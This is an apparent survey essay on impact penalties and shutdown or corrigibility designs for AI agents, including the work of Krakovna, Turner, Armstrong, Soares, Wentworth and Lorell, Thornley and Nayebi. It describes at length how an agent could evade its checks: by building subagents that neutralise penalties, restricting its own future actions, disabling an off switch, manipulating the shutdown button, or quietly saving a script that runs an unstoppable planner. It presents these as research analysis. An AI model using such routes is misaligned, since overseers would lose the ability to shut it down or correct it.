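The design choices that did best in experiments are also the most vulnerable to subagents. Krakovna and colleagues ran each combination of baseline, measure and f for 10,000 practice episodes with each of 20 random seeds. Relative reachability and attainable utility with the stepwise baseline were among the best across the sushi, vase and box grids. In the box grid, the agent must avoid pushing a box into a corner where it can't be retrieved. Turner and colleagues used five grids, and the only one of their designs to pass all five combined the stepwise baseline, rollouts and a penalty for gains as well as losses.

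None of these grids allows the agent to build another agent, so the results are not direct evidence about B, but they do show what designers would give up by choosing a penalty for its resistance to subagents. A loss penalty with the inaction baseline extends to the pair. But in both groups' tests, agents with such a penalty disabled their off switch, and with discounting they also put the rescued vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents using relative reachability without discounting did not put the vase back, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so incurs no penalty. These agents still disabled the switch when only losses were penalized. Penalizing gains as well protected the switch, but the penalty on gains does not extend to B.

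Relative reachability may also be weaker against subagents than the table indicates. Naiff and Goel point out that a subagent allows a gain in power, and a powerful agent can do great damage while keeping its ability to reach other states. In the example with three vases, the penalty for breaking all of them was 0.875 because the robot could not mend them. Suppose B can mend vases and does so whenever A asks. With γ = 1, all eight states remain reachable after A has broken everything, so the penalty is zero. The theorem still holds, since neither A nor the pair has lost any ability, but the vases are broken and may stay that way. Naiff and Goel think greater power would weaken twenty billion questions less, because that penalty compares the actual world with the baseline and includes damage even if A could repair it.

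## Repairs to impact penalties and their limits

Victoria Krakovna's repair keeps the attainable utility penalty but changes its auxiliary goals. In Armstrong's first subagent example, the auxiliary goal gave a reward only when A itself pressed the red button, and B never pressed it. In the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Krakovna pointed out that both details matter. If the goal rewarded a press by anyone and B pressed the button, the rollout after B's creation would include the press and A would incur a penalty. A can therefore avoid the penalty only by creating subagents that achieve none of the auxiliary goals, and designers can look for goals that any subagent would achieve.

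One of Krakovna's suggestions is a goal that rewards every state except the one just before A creates B. The world stays in that state in the rollout without B but leaves it at least once when B acts, so creating B carries a penalty. Armstrong objected that this would require a way to identify subagents in general. Krakovna replied that designers need to recognise only the starting state.

Her example assumes that nothing happens unless A acts. If a person crosses the grid every morning, the world leaves its starting state with or without B, so designers need another goal that inaction doesn't achieve. A goal this sensitive is also affected by every other change A makes, such as moving a cup.

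Armstrong's stronger reply is that the penalty for creating B must also exceed the penalty for A's other useful actions. Designers who want any work from A must set the penalty's weight low enough to allow some useful action. B can control the auxiliary goals more finely than most of A's own actions could, and once B exists, A can stand still without penalty. Creating B may therefore incur a smaller penalty than any safe way of doing the task, though never a smaller penalty than doing nothing forever.

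Krakovna agreed that the comparison matters and described a case where B has an advantage. On a winding road, rollouts compare each turn of the wheel with a crash, so a driving agent incurs a penalty at every bend. Suppose the penalty is 1 unit for each of 20 bends, and 6 units, incurred once, for creating a B that drives. A's total penalty is then 14 units lower if it creates B and sits still. Krakovna regarded this as a general fault in rollouts that designers need to fix.

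### Penalising growth in the agent's own goal

Alex Turner, the first author of *Conservative Agency*, proposed a larger change in 2020. He started with a penalty that has a single auxiliary goal, survival, which gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent is switched on. The agent's total reward is

R(s, a) − λ |Q_aux(s, a) − Q_aux(s, ∅)| / Q_aux(s, ∅),

where R is the task reward and Q_aux is the attainable utility for survival. Survival looks like a good proxy for power, because gathering resources and avoiding shutdown both make survival easier. But A could build a machine that watches it and, if A ever starts pursuing survival, holds it to its original prospects. A's measured ability to survive would then stay constant however much power A gained for its actual task.

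Turner made four changes to the formula.

1. The agent's own reward R replaces the auxiliary goal. An agent gains power in order to obtain more R, so the penalty now measures the very ability that makes power attractive.
2. The comparison leaves out the reward from the current step. Otherwise the agent would incur a penalty for doing its task as well as for becoming better able to do it.
3. The denominator becomes V(s) − Q(s, ∅), where V(s) is the most R the agent could expect from state s. This is what the agent would lose by doing nothing now. The old denominator grew with the agent's power and so reduced the penalty.
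4. Only increases in ability count, so the agent can use up a one-off opportunity or follow a modest plan without penalty.

The result is his equation 5, in which s′ is the next state:

penalty = λ × max(E[V(s′) | a] − E[V(s′) | ∅], 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅)).

Suppose no action earns an immediate reward and there is no discounting. The best action would raise the agent's future prospects to 0.80, a modest one would raise them to 0.60, and inaction would leave them at 0.50. The denominator is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, so the penalty is λ for the best action and λ/3 for the modest one. If the best action led to 0.991 and inaction to 0.990, the penalty for the best action would still be λ. Turner wanted this property because he thought an agent's last gains, say from 0.9 to 0.99, would probably come from taking power away from people.

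### The test and the doubts about it

Turner tried equation 5 in the grid with an off switch, where the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal but will shut down after two turns unless it disables the switch. Under the first formula, the agent can no longer achieve the auxiliary goal once it finishes the level, so finishing brings a penalty of about λ. The total is 1 − λ, so the agent disables the switch whenever λ is at most 1. Under equation 5, it does so only when λ is at most 0.125. Finishing the level no longer brings a penalty, but following the best route towards the goal does.

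The two thresholds are hard to compare because λ multiplies a different quantity in each formula. An agent that leaves the switch alone can't finish the level, so the grid can't show whether equation 5 allows useful work. Turner called the test a sanity check and left open whether the formula would produce mild behaviour in richer environments.

Krakovna thought the formula set the task and the penalty against each other, so that the agent would either do nothing or simply maximise its reward, depending on λ. She suggested an environment in which an agent could put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, put it there and take over the world, or do nothing. A successful formula would produce the first behaviour, rather than just switching between the other two as λ changed.

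She also gave a case in which the formula penalises the wrong thing. An agent that designs new viruses in a laboratory would incur a penalty for reading biology textbooks, because they make it better at its task. It would incur no penalty for accidentally letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic, if the pandemic left its ability at the task unchanged.

Rohin Shah doubted that the rule "optimise R without becoming more able to optimise R" had a clear meaning. Turner compared it to telling a factory manager to make many paperclips without increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair broken machines, make people work longer hours, or switch to a steel that produced fewer defects. He could make sense of the rule only as an instruction to be short-sighted, which would leave the agent useless.

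The new denominator may give the agent an incentive to arrange moments when the best action has a large advantage over inaction, because the penalty is smaller then. Suppose an action raises the agent's prospects by 0.1 when the best action has an advantage of 0.2, so the penalty is λ/2. If the agent first arranges a moment when the advantage is 5, the penalty for the same gain is λ/50. A commenter noticed this and expected such agents to concentrate their opportunities in particular time steps. Turner replied that bounding the reward might prevent the problem, and that he didn't consider equation 5 safe for a highly capable agent.

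Turner later added a note to his proposal, saying that it is a misconception to treat a reward function as a specification of an agent's goal. In many training methods, he argued, reward only determines how each experience changes the agent. If so, putting a penalty into the reward doesn't guarantee that the trained agent will try to keep the penalty low, let alone that B will.

### Restricting one's own future actions

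Equation 5 still gives a penalty of zero for inaction, so A can stand still without penalty once B exists. Turner initially thought that basing the penalty on R itself would stop A from exploiting this. To neutralise the penalty, B would have to keep A's prospects for R the same whatever A did, which seemed to defeat the purpose of building B. A commenter replied that B could cripple A, so that all of A's actions had the same result, and B could then pursue R.

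Armstrong described how A could also avoid a penalty during construction. Suppose building B takes N turns. If A finishes on time, B is programmed to restrain A for one turn and then maximise R. If A pauses once and finishes a turn late, B maximises R immediately. A expects the same R whether it continues building or pauses, so the numerator in equation 5 is zero on every turn. Turner credited a commenter named Ofer with first noticing the problem.

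*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a similar construction that avoids a penalty on A's ability to reach the red button. A assembles B without legs, hardwires its program, and attaches the legs last. B is programmed to stand still until A is clearly not heading for the red button, and then to act freely within a few limits. The penalty calculates A's ability by supposing that A heads for the button. In that case B never moves, so A's measured ability doesn't change. In reality A stays where it is, so B starts moving.

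A commenter worried that this was circular, since B's behaviour would depend on A's best route, which would in turn depend on B's behaviour. Armstrong replied that B could respond to a simple sign, such as whether A starts moving.

In an extreme version, A sits in a box inside B, and B has promised to obey A in circumstances that will never arise, so B is A with fewer restrictions.

A can also evade the penalty without a subagent. In the grid world, a penalty for being able to reach the red button quickly keeps A away from the squares near it. If A disables its own ability to turn while walking, it can go straight past the button without ever becoming able to reach it. Armstrong concluded that an agent can evade any penalty defined by its possible future actions if it can restrict those actions, and Turner basically agreed. Even a perfect definition of subagents would therefore leave the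 loophole open, since a rule against creating B would still allow A to restrict itself.

Armstrong's analysis uses *time-inconsistency*. An agent is time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to limit its own choices later. This is usually a weakness, because others can demand reward from the agent in exchange for limiting its choices.

In his example, a robot starts seven squares from the red button and can reach a blue button by two routes. The short route takes eight turns and comes within three squares of the red button. The long one takes 46 turns and goes as far as 30 squares away. The robot's attainable utility for the red button at distance d is γᵈ, and each step costs the size of the change in that value. Both routes end seven squares from the red button. Let γ = 0.9, give the penalty a weight of 1, and add up the penalties without discounting them. Suppose the robot can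 also block itself from stepping south for the next 14 turns, and that it can't reach the red button without such a step. The plans then have these values:

| Plan | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route | 0.43 | 0.50 | −0.07 |
| Long route | 0.01 | 0.87 | −0.86 |
| Block the step south, then take the short route | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Blocking the step delays the earliest possible press from turn 7 to turn 15, so it incurs a penalty of 0.9⁷ − 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.27. After that, walking to the blue button doesn't change the earliest possible press, which is turn 15 from anywhere along the way. The robot never intended to take the blocked step, so it gains only by changing how its penalty is calculated.

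Armstrong first attributed the problem to the stepwise inaction baseline, which changes after each action. He later attributed it to calculating the best the agent could do, which depends on its available actions. If a penalty depends only on the current state, the previous state and a fixed baseline, it works like an ordinary reward and gives the agent no reason to remove its own options. The "twenty billion questions" penalty meets this condition, although B can still neutralise it under the stepwise baseline.

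Treating the restriction as part of the state doesn't solve the problem. The robot can keep "step south" on its list of actions and put itself in a state where stepping south does nothing. Formally, it is now a consistent reward maximiser, but it has made the same choice. As Shah put it, the penalty then depends on whether the robot has restricted itself, which designers presumably don't want.

A commenter on Armstrong's example thought that solving time-inconsistency without bringing back offsetting or interference would help considerably with the subagent problem. The commenter also said that a self-imposed restriction can be good, because an agent that increases its power only in a narrow, specialised way may be safer than one that gains power in general.

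Turner considered replacing inaction in the formula with a random action, so that doing nothing would no longer guarantee a penalty of zero. A commenter thought this would force A either to accept a large penalty or to give B random orders. The commenter later withdrew the suggestion for agents with many actions, because A could arrange for most of those actions to result in B pursuing the main reward.

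Turner argued that earlier objections to attainable utility had been fixable, so it would be surprising if this one were not. Armstrong reversed the argument, since critics had kept finding ways to break impact measures that their designers expected to work. But Armstrong was surprised that the penalty on losing ability had survived. Turner himself thought it somewhat more likely than not that no clean solution exists.

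Experiments could test part of this disagreement. In 2020 Krakovna wrote that she believed Armstrong was implementing the subagent gridworlds, and Turner thought building one would be a good project for a newcomer to the field. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* relies on diagrams and calculated values. These show that an agent that plans perfectly could escape the penalty, but not that a trained agent would learn to do so.

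### Distinguishing people from subagents

One possible way to remove the loophole is to drop the comparison with inaction, so that A incurs a penalty whenever an auxiliary goal becomes easy to achieve, whatever the cause. A commenter on the same post saw that this would give A a reason to stop people from becoming good at the goal. Turner corrected the details, saying that if A could observe the whole world, it would stop people from actually pursuing the goal. He thought the change might work if A could observe only part of the world.

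The commenter concluded that the loophole exists because the penalty doesn't distinguish between humans and subagents. The commenter had illustrated this with Carl, whose parents may or may not be responsible for the vase he breaks. The commenter thought simple penalties would fail in complicated environments unless they included facts about the particular setting.

Turner's reply, that responsibility is a red herring, depends partly on evidence that simple penalties also work in complicated environments. Turner (2022) reports in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that attainable utility preservation produced conservative behaviour both in small grids and in complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells change by fixed rules. In these complex environments, the agent had to build some patterns without disturbing others, and one randomly generated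 auxiliary goal was enough in most levels.

These results resolve the doubt about complexity, but they are weak evidence on responsibility. Turner said that people could affect the level in these environments only through the agent, so there was no one like Carl. He also expected side effects far from the agent to be harder to detect, and a subagent could easily cause such effects.

Turner has a good case on the narrower question. A penalty that compares the world with a fixed baseline in which A never acted can count the broken vase without deciding whether Alice, Bob or Carl is to blame. But it also counts whatever people freely do in response to A. If A publishes a recipe and thousands of people cook it, designers must either accept the penalty or use some account of responsibility to decide which responses to exclude.

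### Future tasks and human power

Other penalties depend on what an agent could still do if its designers gave it a new task. Let F(i) be the probability that the designers will ask for state i, and let N be the number of steps the agent would need to reach it. The simplest version rewards the agent for the sum of F(i)γᴺ over all possible tasks.

This creates a reason to interfere. In the sushi restaurant, the agent could satisfy a later request for an eaten or an uneaten dish while the dish is still on the belt, but only for an eaten one afterwards. Let F(0) be the probability of a request for the uneaten dish and F(1) the probability of a request for the eaten one. The agent then gains by keeping the dish on the belt if

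F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1).

With γ = 0.9, this holds whenever F(0) is more than a tenth of F(1).

A version with a baseline avoids this by giving full credit only for abilities that would also exist in the baseline world. It replaces γᴺ with γ to the power max(N, N′), where N′ is the number of steps needed from the baseline state. If the world contains no randomness, this equals

γᴺ′ − max(γᴺ′ − γᴺ, 0).

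Under an inaction baseline, the first term is fixed, and the second is the loss penalty from relative reachability. The earlier result therefore applies too, and once B exists, the penalty limits only losses.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a reason to preserve an agent's ability to do future tasks. It considers an agent that starts with an imperfect objective and learns the true one later. The best policy balances the imperfect reward against the ability to do a range of future tasks. This tradeoff could discourage A from creating an independent B, because B might continue with the old objective after A had learned the true one. But it would also encourage A to create a B that it controls, because B's abilities would help A with any later task.

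These formulas all measure the agent's abilities, while people mainly care about their own. Shah asked why limiting A's ability to achieve its goal should preserve people's ability to achieve theirs. One possible answer is that people keep their power as long as A has little, but Shah doubted this would work unless the penalty was strong enough to stop A from doing anything.

Designers could instead measure the most people could achieve toward each of many goals, given how A, B and everything else would respond. A penalty for reducing this human power below a fixed inaction baseline would count an obstacle whether it came from A, B or anything else, so nobody would need to identify B. The penalty should count only losses, since a penalty for gains would give A a reason to keep people weak.

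The calculation would still have to imagine people acting differently, so A could exploit it through promises. B might be programmed to return control of a power station if the townspeople ask in a particular way. Their measured power would then be as high as before, even if none of them knew how to ask. Designers could count only actions that people know about and could realistically take, but they would then need a model of human knowledge and ability, and A might gain by influencing what people know. They would also have to decide how to compare one person's loss with another's gain.

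## Making shutdown and correction extend to created agents

Impact penalties limit how much A changes the world. People may also want to stop A or give it a different goal, but this achieves little if B continues the old task. A design for safe shutdown therefore has to give A a reason to build only agents that also shut down.

Soares and colleagues define corrigibility so that it extends to created agents. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, and it repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself and creates new systems, so it may create an agent only if that agent is corrigible too.

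They study a simplified case, an agent with a shutdown button, and set five requirements for its goal:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to make someone else press it.
4. It constructs subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

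The fourth requirement mentions subagents and successors without defining them, and it conflicts with the fifth. Making sure that B obeys the button takes time and effort that A could spend on its task, and the list includes no rule for how much A should give up. Soares and colleagues reject "at all costs" because A might then waste resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

### Utility indifference

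In their model, A acts, sees whether someone has pressed the button, and then acts again. The utility function U_N scores outcomes by the normal goal, and U_S rewards shutting down. The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains the appeal of this combination. An agent with such a goal should write a shutdown function into its own code if it finds none, and the hope is that it would preserve the same behaviour in any subagents or successors.

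But A then cares whether the button is pressed. If normal operation is worth more to it, it will use resources to prevent a press. If shutdown is worth more, it may deliberately do something harmful to alarm the programmers into pressing the button.

*Utility indifference*, a technique that Armstrong devised, adds a correction f to remove this difference. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, if A's first action is a,

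U = U_N if nobody presses the button;

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

The expected value of U is now E[U_N | no press, a] with or without a press, so A won't give up any expected utility to change the probability of a press. After a press, f(a) is a fixed number, so A maximizes U_S by shutting down.

Soares and colleagues prove that this design "fails entirely" on the fourth requirement. They imagine A starting a construction project in which software that A writes will control the heavy machinery. A could write software that brings the machinery to a safe halt when someone presses the button. Suppose this makes the project very slightly less efficient. With invented figures:

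| Machinery | U_N if no press | U_S if press | Correction f | Total if press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts when someone presses the button | 99 | 50 | 49 | 99 |
| Ignores the button | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

A chooses the machinery that ignores the button, and would still do so if U_S were minus a billion, because the correction compensates A for whatever it loses under U_S. As a result, no loss during shutdown can outweigh even the smallest gain in normal operation.

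A better definition of a subagent would not help here. U_S already heavily penalises A for leaving the machinery running, but the correction cancels the penalty. Without the correction, and with a 50% chance of a button press, the machinery that halts would be worth 74.5 and the machinery that keeps running −450. A would then choose the machinery that halts, but it would also give up as much as 24.5 in expected utility to disable the button. Once it had disabled the button, it would again prefer the machinery that keeps running.

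Soares and colleagues note that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but makes agents act as if they had false beliefs, for example by taking bad gambles.

Their version also gives A a reason to "manage the news". Suppose A gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the coin has an expected value of 5. But A could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. If the button isn't pressed, the coin must then have landed heads, so E[U_N | no press] rises to 10. A therefore builds the arm to control its own shutdown, although the arm doesn't affect the coin and perhaps isn't even an agent.

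### Two components that bargain over the button

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) describes an agent designed to overcome these failures. The agent has two components, one that maximises U_N and one that maximises U_S. If either component vetoes an action, the agent takes a default action instead. The components can also negotiate and make binding contracts.

The normal component plans as if the button stays unpressed, and the shutdown component plans as if it is pressed. Both treat this as an *intervention*, a change that comes from outside the causal model, so neither expects anything in the world to influence the button. This prevents the trick with the coin, because setting the button to "unpressed" leaves the coin equally likely to land either way, and the arm is then worth nothing.

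Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the two components bet all their influence on the button's state. Each is certain that it will win, so both agree that the winner will control everything the agent does once that state is known.

Second, whatever the agent does before then must be at least as good as the default action for both components. This condition extends shutdown to B's creations, and to anything they create. Suppose doing nothing is worth 20 to the normal component and 40 to the shutdown component. Machinery that halts when the button is pressed is worth 99 and 50, so both accept it. Machinery that ignores the button is worth 100 and −1,000, so the shutdown component vetoes it. The shutdown component would also veto a machine that obeyed the button but built others that didn't, provided the component could foresee this.

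Third, the agent won't try to manipulate the button, since neither component thinks this is possible. Wentworth and Lorell are least confident of this claim. If it holds, it should also apply to B, because both components would regard any effort by B to influence the button as wasted.

The proposal's veto works without a definition of a subagent, but only if U_S gives a low score to a world in which B keeps running. If U_S checks only whether A's own hardware is off, the shutdown component has no reason to veto B. Designers must either define which other machines should stop or describe a safe shutdown as a state of the whole world. Soares and colleagues show how hard the second option is by asking whether A, having begun a building, should abandon its heavy machinery at once, which might endanger people nearby, or spend days taking the building down.

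One commenter on the proposal suggested that the components might agree to build a B that checks the button only in the first round and then follows the winner's goal forever. Both would accept, since each expects to win. Another commenter replied that the basic model includes only one opportunity to press the button. For longer periods, Wentworth and Lorell use a separate component for each time at which someone might first press it. A component that expects a press in round five would presumably veto a B that stopped checking after round one.

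Copies of A pose a related problem. If the components take the incoming signal for granted, they might leave out the receiver when they copy themselves, and the copies would never learn of a press. The reply in the comments was that each component expects the button itself to be in its favour, so each wants every copy to read it accurately. That works if the components' assumption is about the physical button and not a signal inside A, but they then need to agree with each other and with the human operators on what counts as the button.

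A more serious limitation is that B may respond to a button nobody can reach. The shutdown component vetoes machines that ignore the button but doesn't protect the button or the people who might press it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agent wouldn't particularly care if a useful action killed the operators as a side effect. One commenter expected both components to favor locking the button in a guarded vault, where no human could interfere with their bet. The proposal therefore addresses the fourth requirement for the button but not the broader aim of preserving people's ability to correct the system.

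The false assumptions may also let an outsider win money from the agent, because it would bet as if the button's state had nothing to do with whether a human presses it. Wentworth and Lorell also have to choose a default action that is safe for people but worse for the shutdown component than some useful plan. Otherwise that component would veto every useful plan, and the agent would do nothing.

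A component might also try to escape the arrangement and act in the world on its own, for instance by hacking its way out of the negotiation. Wentworth and Lorell leave open how to prevent this. A component that escaped could act without the other's consent, including by building a B that the other would have vetoed.

The interventions seem essential. In *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem*, A.H. (2024) applied a standard bargaining rule to two components, but the resulting agent wasn't corrigible. Wentworth replied that the main thing missing was the interventions, which remove the incentive to manipulate the button.

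### Judging shutdown by its results

Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt define human control by what happens to the overseer. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) presents their *shutdown games* as a class of causal diagrams. In these games, a system can't be expected to harm its overseer if three conditions hold. The system must be obedient, meaning it shuts down when instructed. It must also be cautious, which concerns how well the overseer fares if it shuts down. Finally, the overseer must be vigilant, shutting the system down whenever letting it continue looks worse than stopping it.

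Carey lists copying as one way shutdown can fail, since a system's copies may keep influencing the world after the original stops. The theorem covers this case without defining a copy or a subagent. If A shuts down and its copies leave the overseer worse off on average, at least one of the three conditions must have failed. But the theorem doesn't require the copies to stop. A harmless B could keep running even if people wanted it off, and an overseer who doesn't know about B may find it hard to judge whether shutdown is safe.

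Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* adds a safety layer to an agent that maximises utility. Holtman proves that the layer works in a large class of "non-hostile" universes and says the agents acquire an incentive to protect the layer's key elements. Hostile universes may contain forces strong enough to break the layer.

Whether this incentive extends to successors is disputed. A critic in the comments on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* argued that before the button is pressed, Holtman's agent plans as if it will pursue its normal goal forever, so it would rather build successors that never stop. A defender answered that one version of the agent is indifferent between stoppable and unstoppable subagents, but that another is corrigible in this respect. The defender added that in Holtman's simulator, an agent didn't build a shutdown-resistant successor when it could have.

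In one proposed test, an agent chooses between a machine that makes petrol cars forever and one that switches to electric cars when someone presses a button. The agent normally values petrol cars but should value electric ones after a press. A critic predicted that it would choose the first machine. Under utility indifference, it would judge both machines as if nobody would press the button, so it would have no preference between them. If it expected a press but still valued only petrol cars, it would choose the first. To meet the fourth requirement, it must strictly prefer the second, even when that machine costs slightly more.

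Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* starts from the difficulty of making an agent that always wants what people want. A shutdown button would reduce the danger if it always worked and remained under human control. Thornley therefore gives the agent incomplete preferences. It has preferences between outcomes in which it shuts down at the same time, but none between earlier and later shutdown. It should then be unwilling to give up anything to delay or hasten its own shutdown.

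Thornley states the shutdown problem without the fourth requirement. Defenders of the design concede that it is hard to make agents always prefer subagents that people can shut down, but they are optimistic for two reasons. To build a capable B that resists shutdown, A would probably have to train it, and A would then face its own problem of getting B to do what A wants. A also won't give anything up to hide B's construction if it would gain only a later shutdown, so people are more likely to notice.

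Both reasons are weaker if B helps A to reach its normal goal. Suppose that goal covers what happens after A stops. Of two outcomes in which A shuts down at noon, A may then prefer the one in which B continues the work all afternoon. The design allows this preference because the shutdown time is the same in both outcomes, and A may give something up to hide B. To prevent this, designers could make A's goal count only what happens before A's shutdown, or they could count B as part of A when they define the shutdown time. The second option requires a definition of B.

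### Nayebi's five utilities

Aran Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, claims to meet all five requirements. The paper begins with an impossibility result for agents that maximise the discounted sum of a single reward. It considers environments with three features:

- an "off" action, after which the agent gets nothing;
- a "rewire" action, which permanently replaces the reward with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward;
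- catastrophic states that people want to avoid but that the reward function scores positively.

Nayebi concludes that no single reward function can satisfy the five requirements in every such environment. An agent with a single reward function resists shutdown whenever continuing is worth more than zero, and it rewires itself if it can. For example, if genuine rewards are at most 1 per round, rewiring yields a reward of 3 per round and γ is 0.9, then rewiring is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, while honest work is worth at most 10. If an especially large reward can be reached only through a catastrophe, the agent will go through the catastrophe to get it.

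These environments build in much of the conclusion, since they assume that catastrophes score well and that the agent can rewrite its reward. Nayebi's own design replaces the single reward with five utilities, in order of priority:

1. *Deference* is +1 if the agent waits for approval before acting, and −1 if it acts without approval or turns itself off.
2. *Switch access* penalises any change in the expected ability of the off switch to work.
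3. *Truthfulness* is +1 if every sentence the agent utters is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. *Low impact* penalises changes in a set of auxiliary goals, as in attainable utility preservation, but uses the agent's beliefs about the world because it can't observe everything.
5. *Task utility* measures ordinary usefulness and lies between −K and K.

The agent still maximises one number, a sum of the five utilities with weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅ > 0. Nayebi avoids the impossibility result by making the gaps between the weights so large that the safety terms always outweigh the task:

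α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Kα₅;

α₃ > ½α₄ + Kα₅;

α₄ > (2K/|c|)α₅,

where |c| has to be the size of the smallest possible non-zero impact penalty. With K = 1 and |c| = 0.5, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 are sufficient. The design also pays the agent directly for deferring to people, and Nayebi expects designers to hard-wire the utilities so that the agent can't rewrite them. These two features probably matter as much as having five utilities.

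The single-step theorem covers one round of a game in which neither the human nor the agent sees everything. Every optimal agent waits for approval, leaves the switch working, says only true things and has no impact penalty. Within those limits, it performs its task as well as it can.

To prove the first part, Nayebi takes an agent that sometimes acts without approval and changes only those moves to waiting. Each change gains 2α₁ because deference rises from −1 to +1. In the worst case, the agent loses 2α₃ in truthfulness, α₄ in impact and 2Kα₅ in task utility. With the weights above, the gain is 20 and the greatest possible loss is 12 + 5 + 2 = 19, so waiting is always better. The proofs for truthfulness and impact follow the same pattern.

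Corrigibility in this sense doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In one of Nayebi's examples, an agent always waits for approval and a careless human always gives it. If acting is worth −2 and shutting down −1, the agent acts and the result is −2, even though the agent is corrigible throughout. To show that people benefit, Nayebi adds Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution.

The theorem also covers an agent that has learned its utilities imperfectly and doesn't plan perfectly. The probability of a failure is then at most a constant times the total error. For the weights above, the constant is 3.2, so if the total error is 0.01, the probability of a failure is at most 3.2 per cent.

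### Many rounds and spawned agents

Only the multi-round version includes created agents. Its available actions include spawn(θ), which starts a new process from a description θ (source code, network weights or a prompt). The state of the world includes a list of the descriptions of all active subagents.

Nayebi's definition of multi-step corrigibility requires every spawned agent to shut down on request, leave the switch alone and spawn only agents that do the same. Nayebi defines the spawn action so that B inherits A's five utilities, and the theorem derives B's obedience from this assumption rather than from A's incentives.

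The theorem then limits the probability that A will, in any of T rounds, act without approval, turn itself off, lie or incur an impact penalty:

P(failure) ≤ e × C × (1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ^−(T−1)).

Here e combines the planning error with four times the error in the learned utilities, divided by 1 − γ. C depends on the safety margins, which measure how much A gains in one round by correcting each kind of fault. Each margin must be larger than 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where S = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Kα₅, because a different move now can change the rewards in later rounds by as much as that.

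This condition is demanding. In the extended 2025 version, which contains the proofs, Nayebi states that suitable weights exist for γ below 1/3 in the most favourable case, and recommends limiting the size of rewards when γ is higher. Even 1/3 appears too high. The margin for impact is at most α₄, and the first four weights add up to more than 4α₄ because α₄ is the smallest of them. The margin must therefore exceed 8α₄γ/(1 − γ), which is possible only if γ is below 1/9. Such an agent gives the next round less than a ninth of the weight of the present one.

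The bound also grows quickly with the number of rounds, because a fault in a late round barely affects the discounted total. A planner can therefore be close to optimal overall and still misbehave in late rounds. With γ = 0.05, the sum in brackets is 421 for three rounds and 168,421 for five. If limits on rewards made γ = 0.9 possible, the sum would still be about 339,000 for 100 rounds. When there is no error, the bound is zero for any number of rounds.

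Two further guarantees provide little reassurance. The first concerns the gradual loss of human control, which Nayebi models as a meter that runs from 0 to 1. If A never fails, the probability that the meter passes a level λ within T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). For λ = 0.5 and ten rounds, this bound is 98.8 per cent. The second guarantee, that people benefit over many rounds, requires the task utility to be at its maximum in every round, which permits no error.

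### An unrecognised creation

The theorem covers agents that A starts with the spawn action. This fits current coding agents, whose designers can control the tool call that starts a subagent. The theorem applies less well if θ is only a prompt, because telling a process to value something doesn't make it maximise a particular utility function.

Suppose an office assistant, A, asks permission to save a maintenance script, and a person approves. An existing scheduler runs the script every night, and the script turns out to contain a capable planner, B, that pursues A's task and has no off switch. Because A used the action "write" and not "spawn", B isn't on the list of created agents and inherits none of A's shutdown or correction requirements.

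This may not affect any of the five utilities. A waited for approval, and its own switch still works. Its description of the script, "This script tidies the files every night", may be true. Nayebi says the impact penalty blocks true but misleading statements that lead towards irreversible outcomes, but it can do so only if the outcome affects one of the auxiliary goals. On the day A saves the script, it adds one file, which may not affect any of those goals.

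On later nights, B's effects cancel out of the penalty because it uses the stepwise inaction baseline. The 2025 version instead used a baseline in which doing nothing leaves the world exactly as it was. That penalty would count what B does each night, but it would also give A a reason to interfere with other people.

One suggested auxiliary goal is to check whether anything has altered the agent's values, but this check covers only A's values, not B's. The theorem's definition of failure also covers only A's actions, not those of agents it creates. B could therefore ignore every shutdown command while A's probability of failure remained zero. The theorem neither implies nor rules out that A would build such a B.

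Nayebi thus defines a subagent as whatever the spawn action starts. Like a definition by origin, it includes a copy that A launches openly and excludes an employee whom A has persuaded. Designers could extend the list to everything A sets in motion, but they would then have to decide whether the employee and the boulder count as subagents.

Recognised subagents also make human vigilance harder to assume. If A spawns a thousand agents that all wait for approval, someone has to judge a thousand requests each round. The probability that at least one agent fails could also be up to a thousand times the bound for a single agent.

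### Checking an arbitrary agent

Inheritance also fails if an attacker overwrites B's values. Nayebi therefore considers inspecting agents to decide whether they will ever violate corrigibility, and proves that no algorithm can do this in every case. For any computer program, one can build an agent that runs it and violates corrigibility if and only if the program finishes. An algorithm that could always tell whether such an agent will ever violate corrigibility could also tell whether any program eventually finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

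This rules out a universal test for subagents, but A doesn't need one. It could limit itself to building agents of a kind it can check, such as exact copies of itself or programs with a fixed list of moves.

Nayebi also shows that checking becomes feasible, with a manageable running time, if the verifier examines only a limited number of steps, H. The verifier simulates the agent many times and counts how often it misbehaves within H steps. The verifier can also add random noise to the answers so that the check doesn't reveal private data or the agent's internal details.

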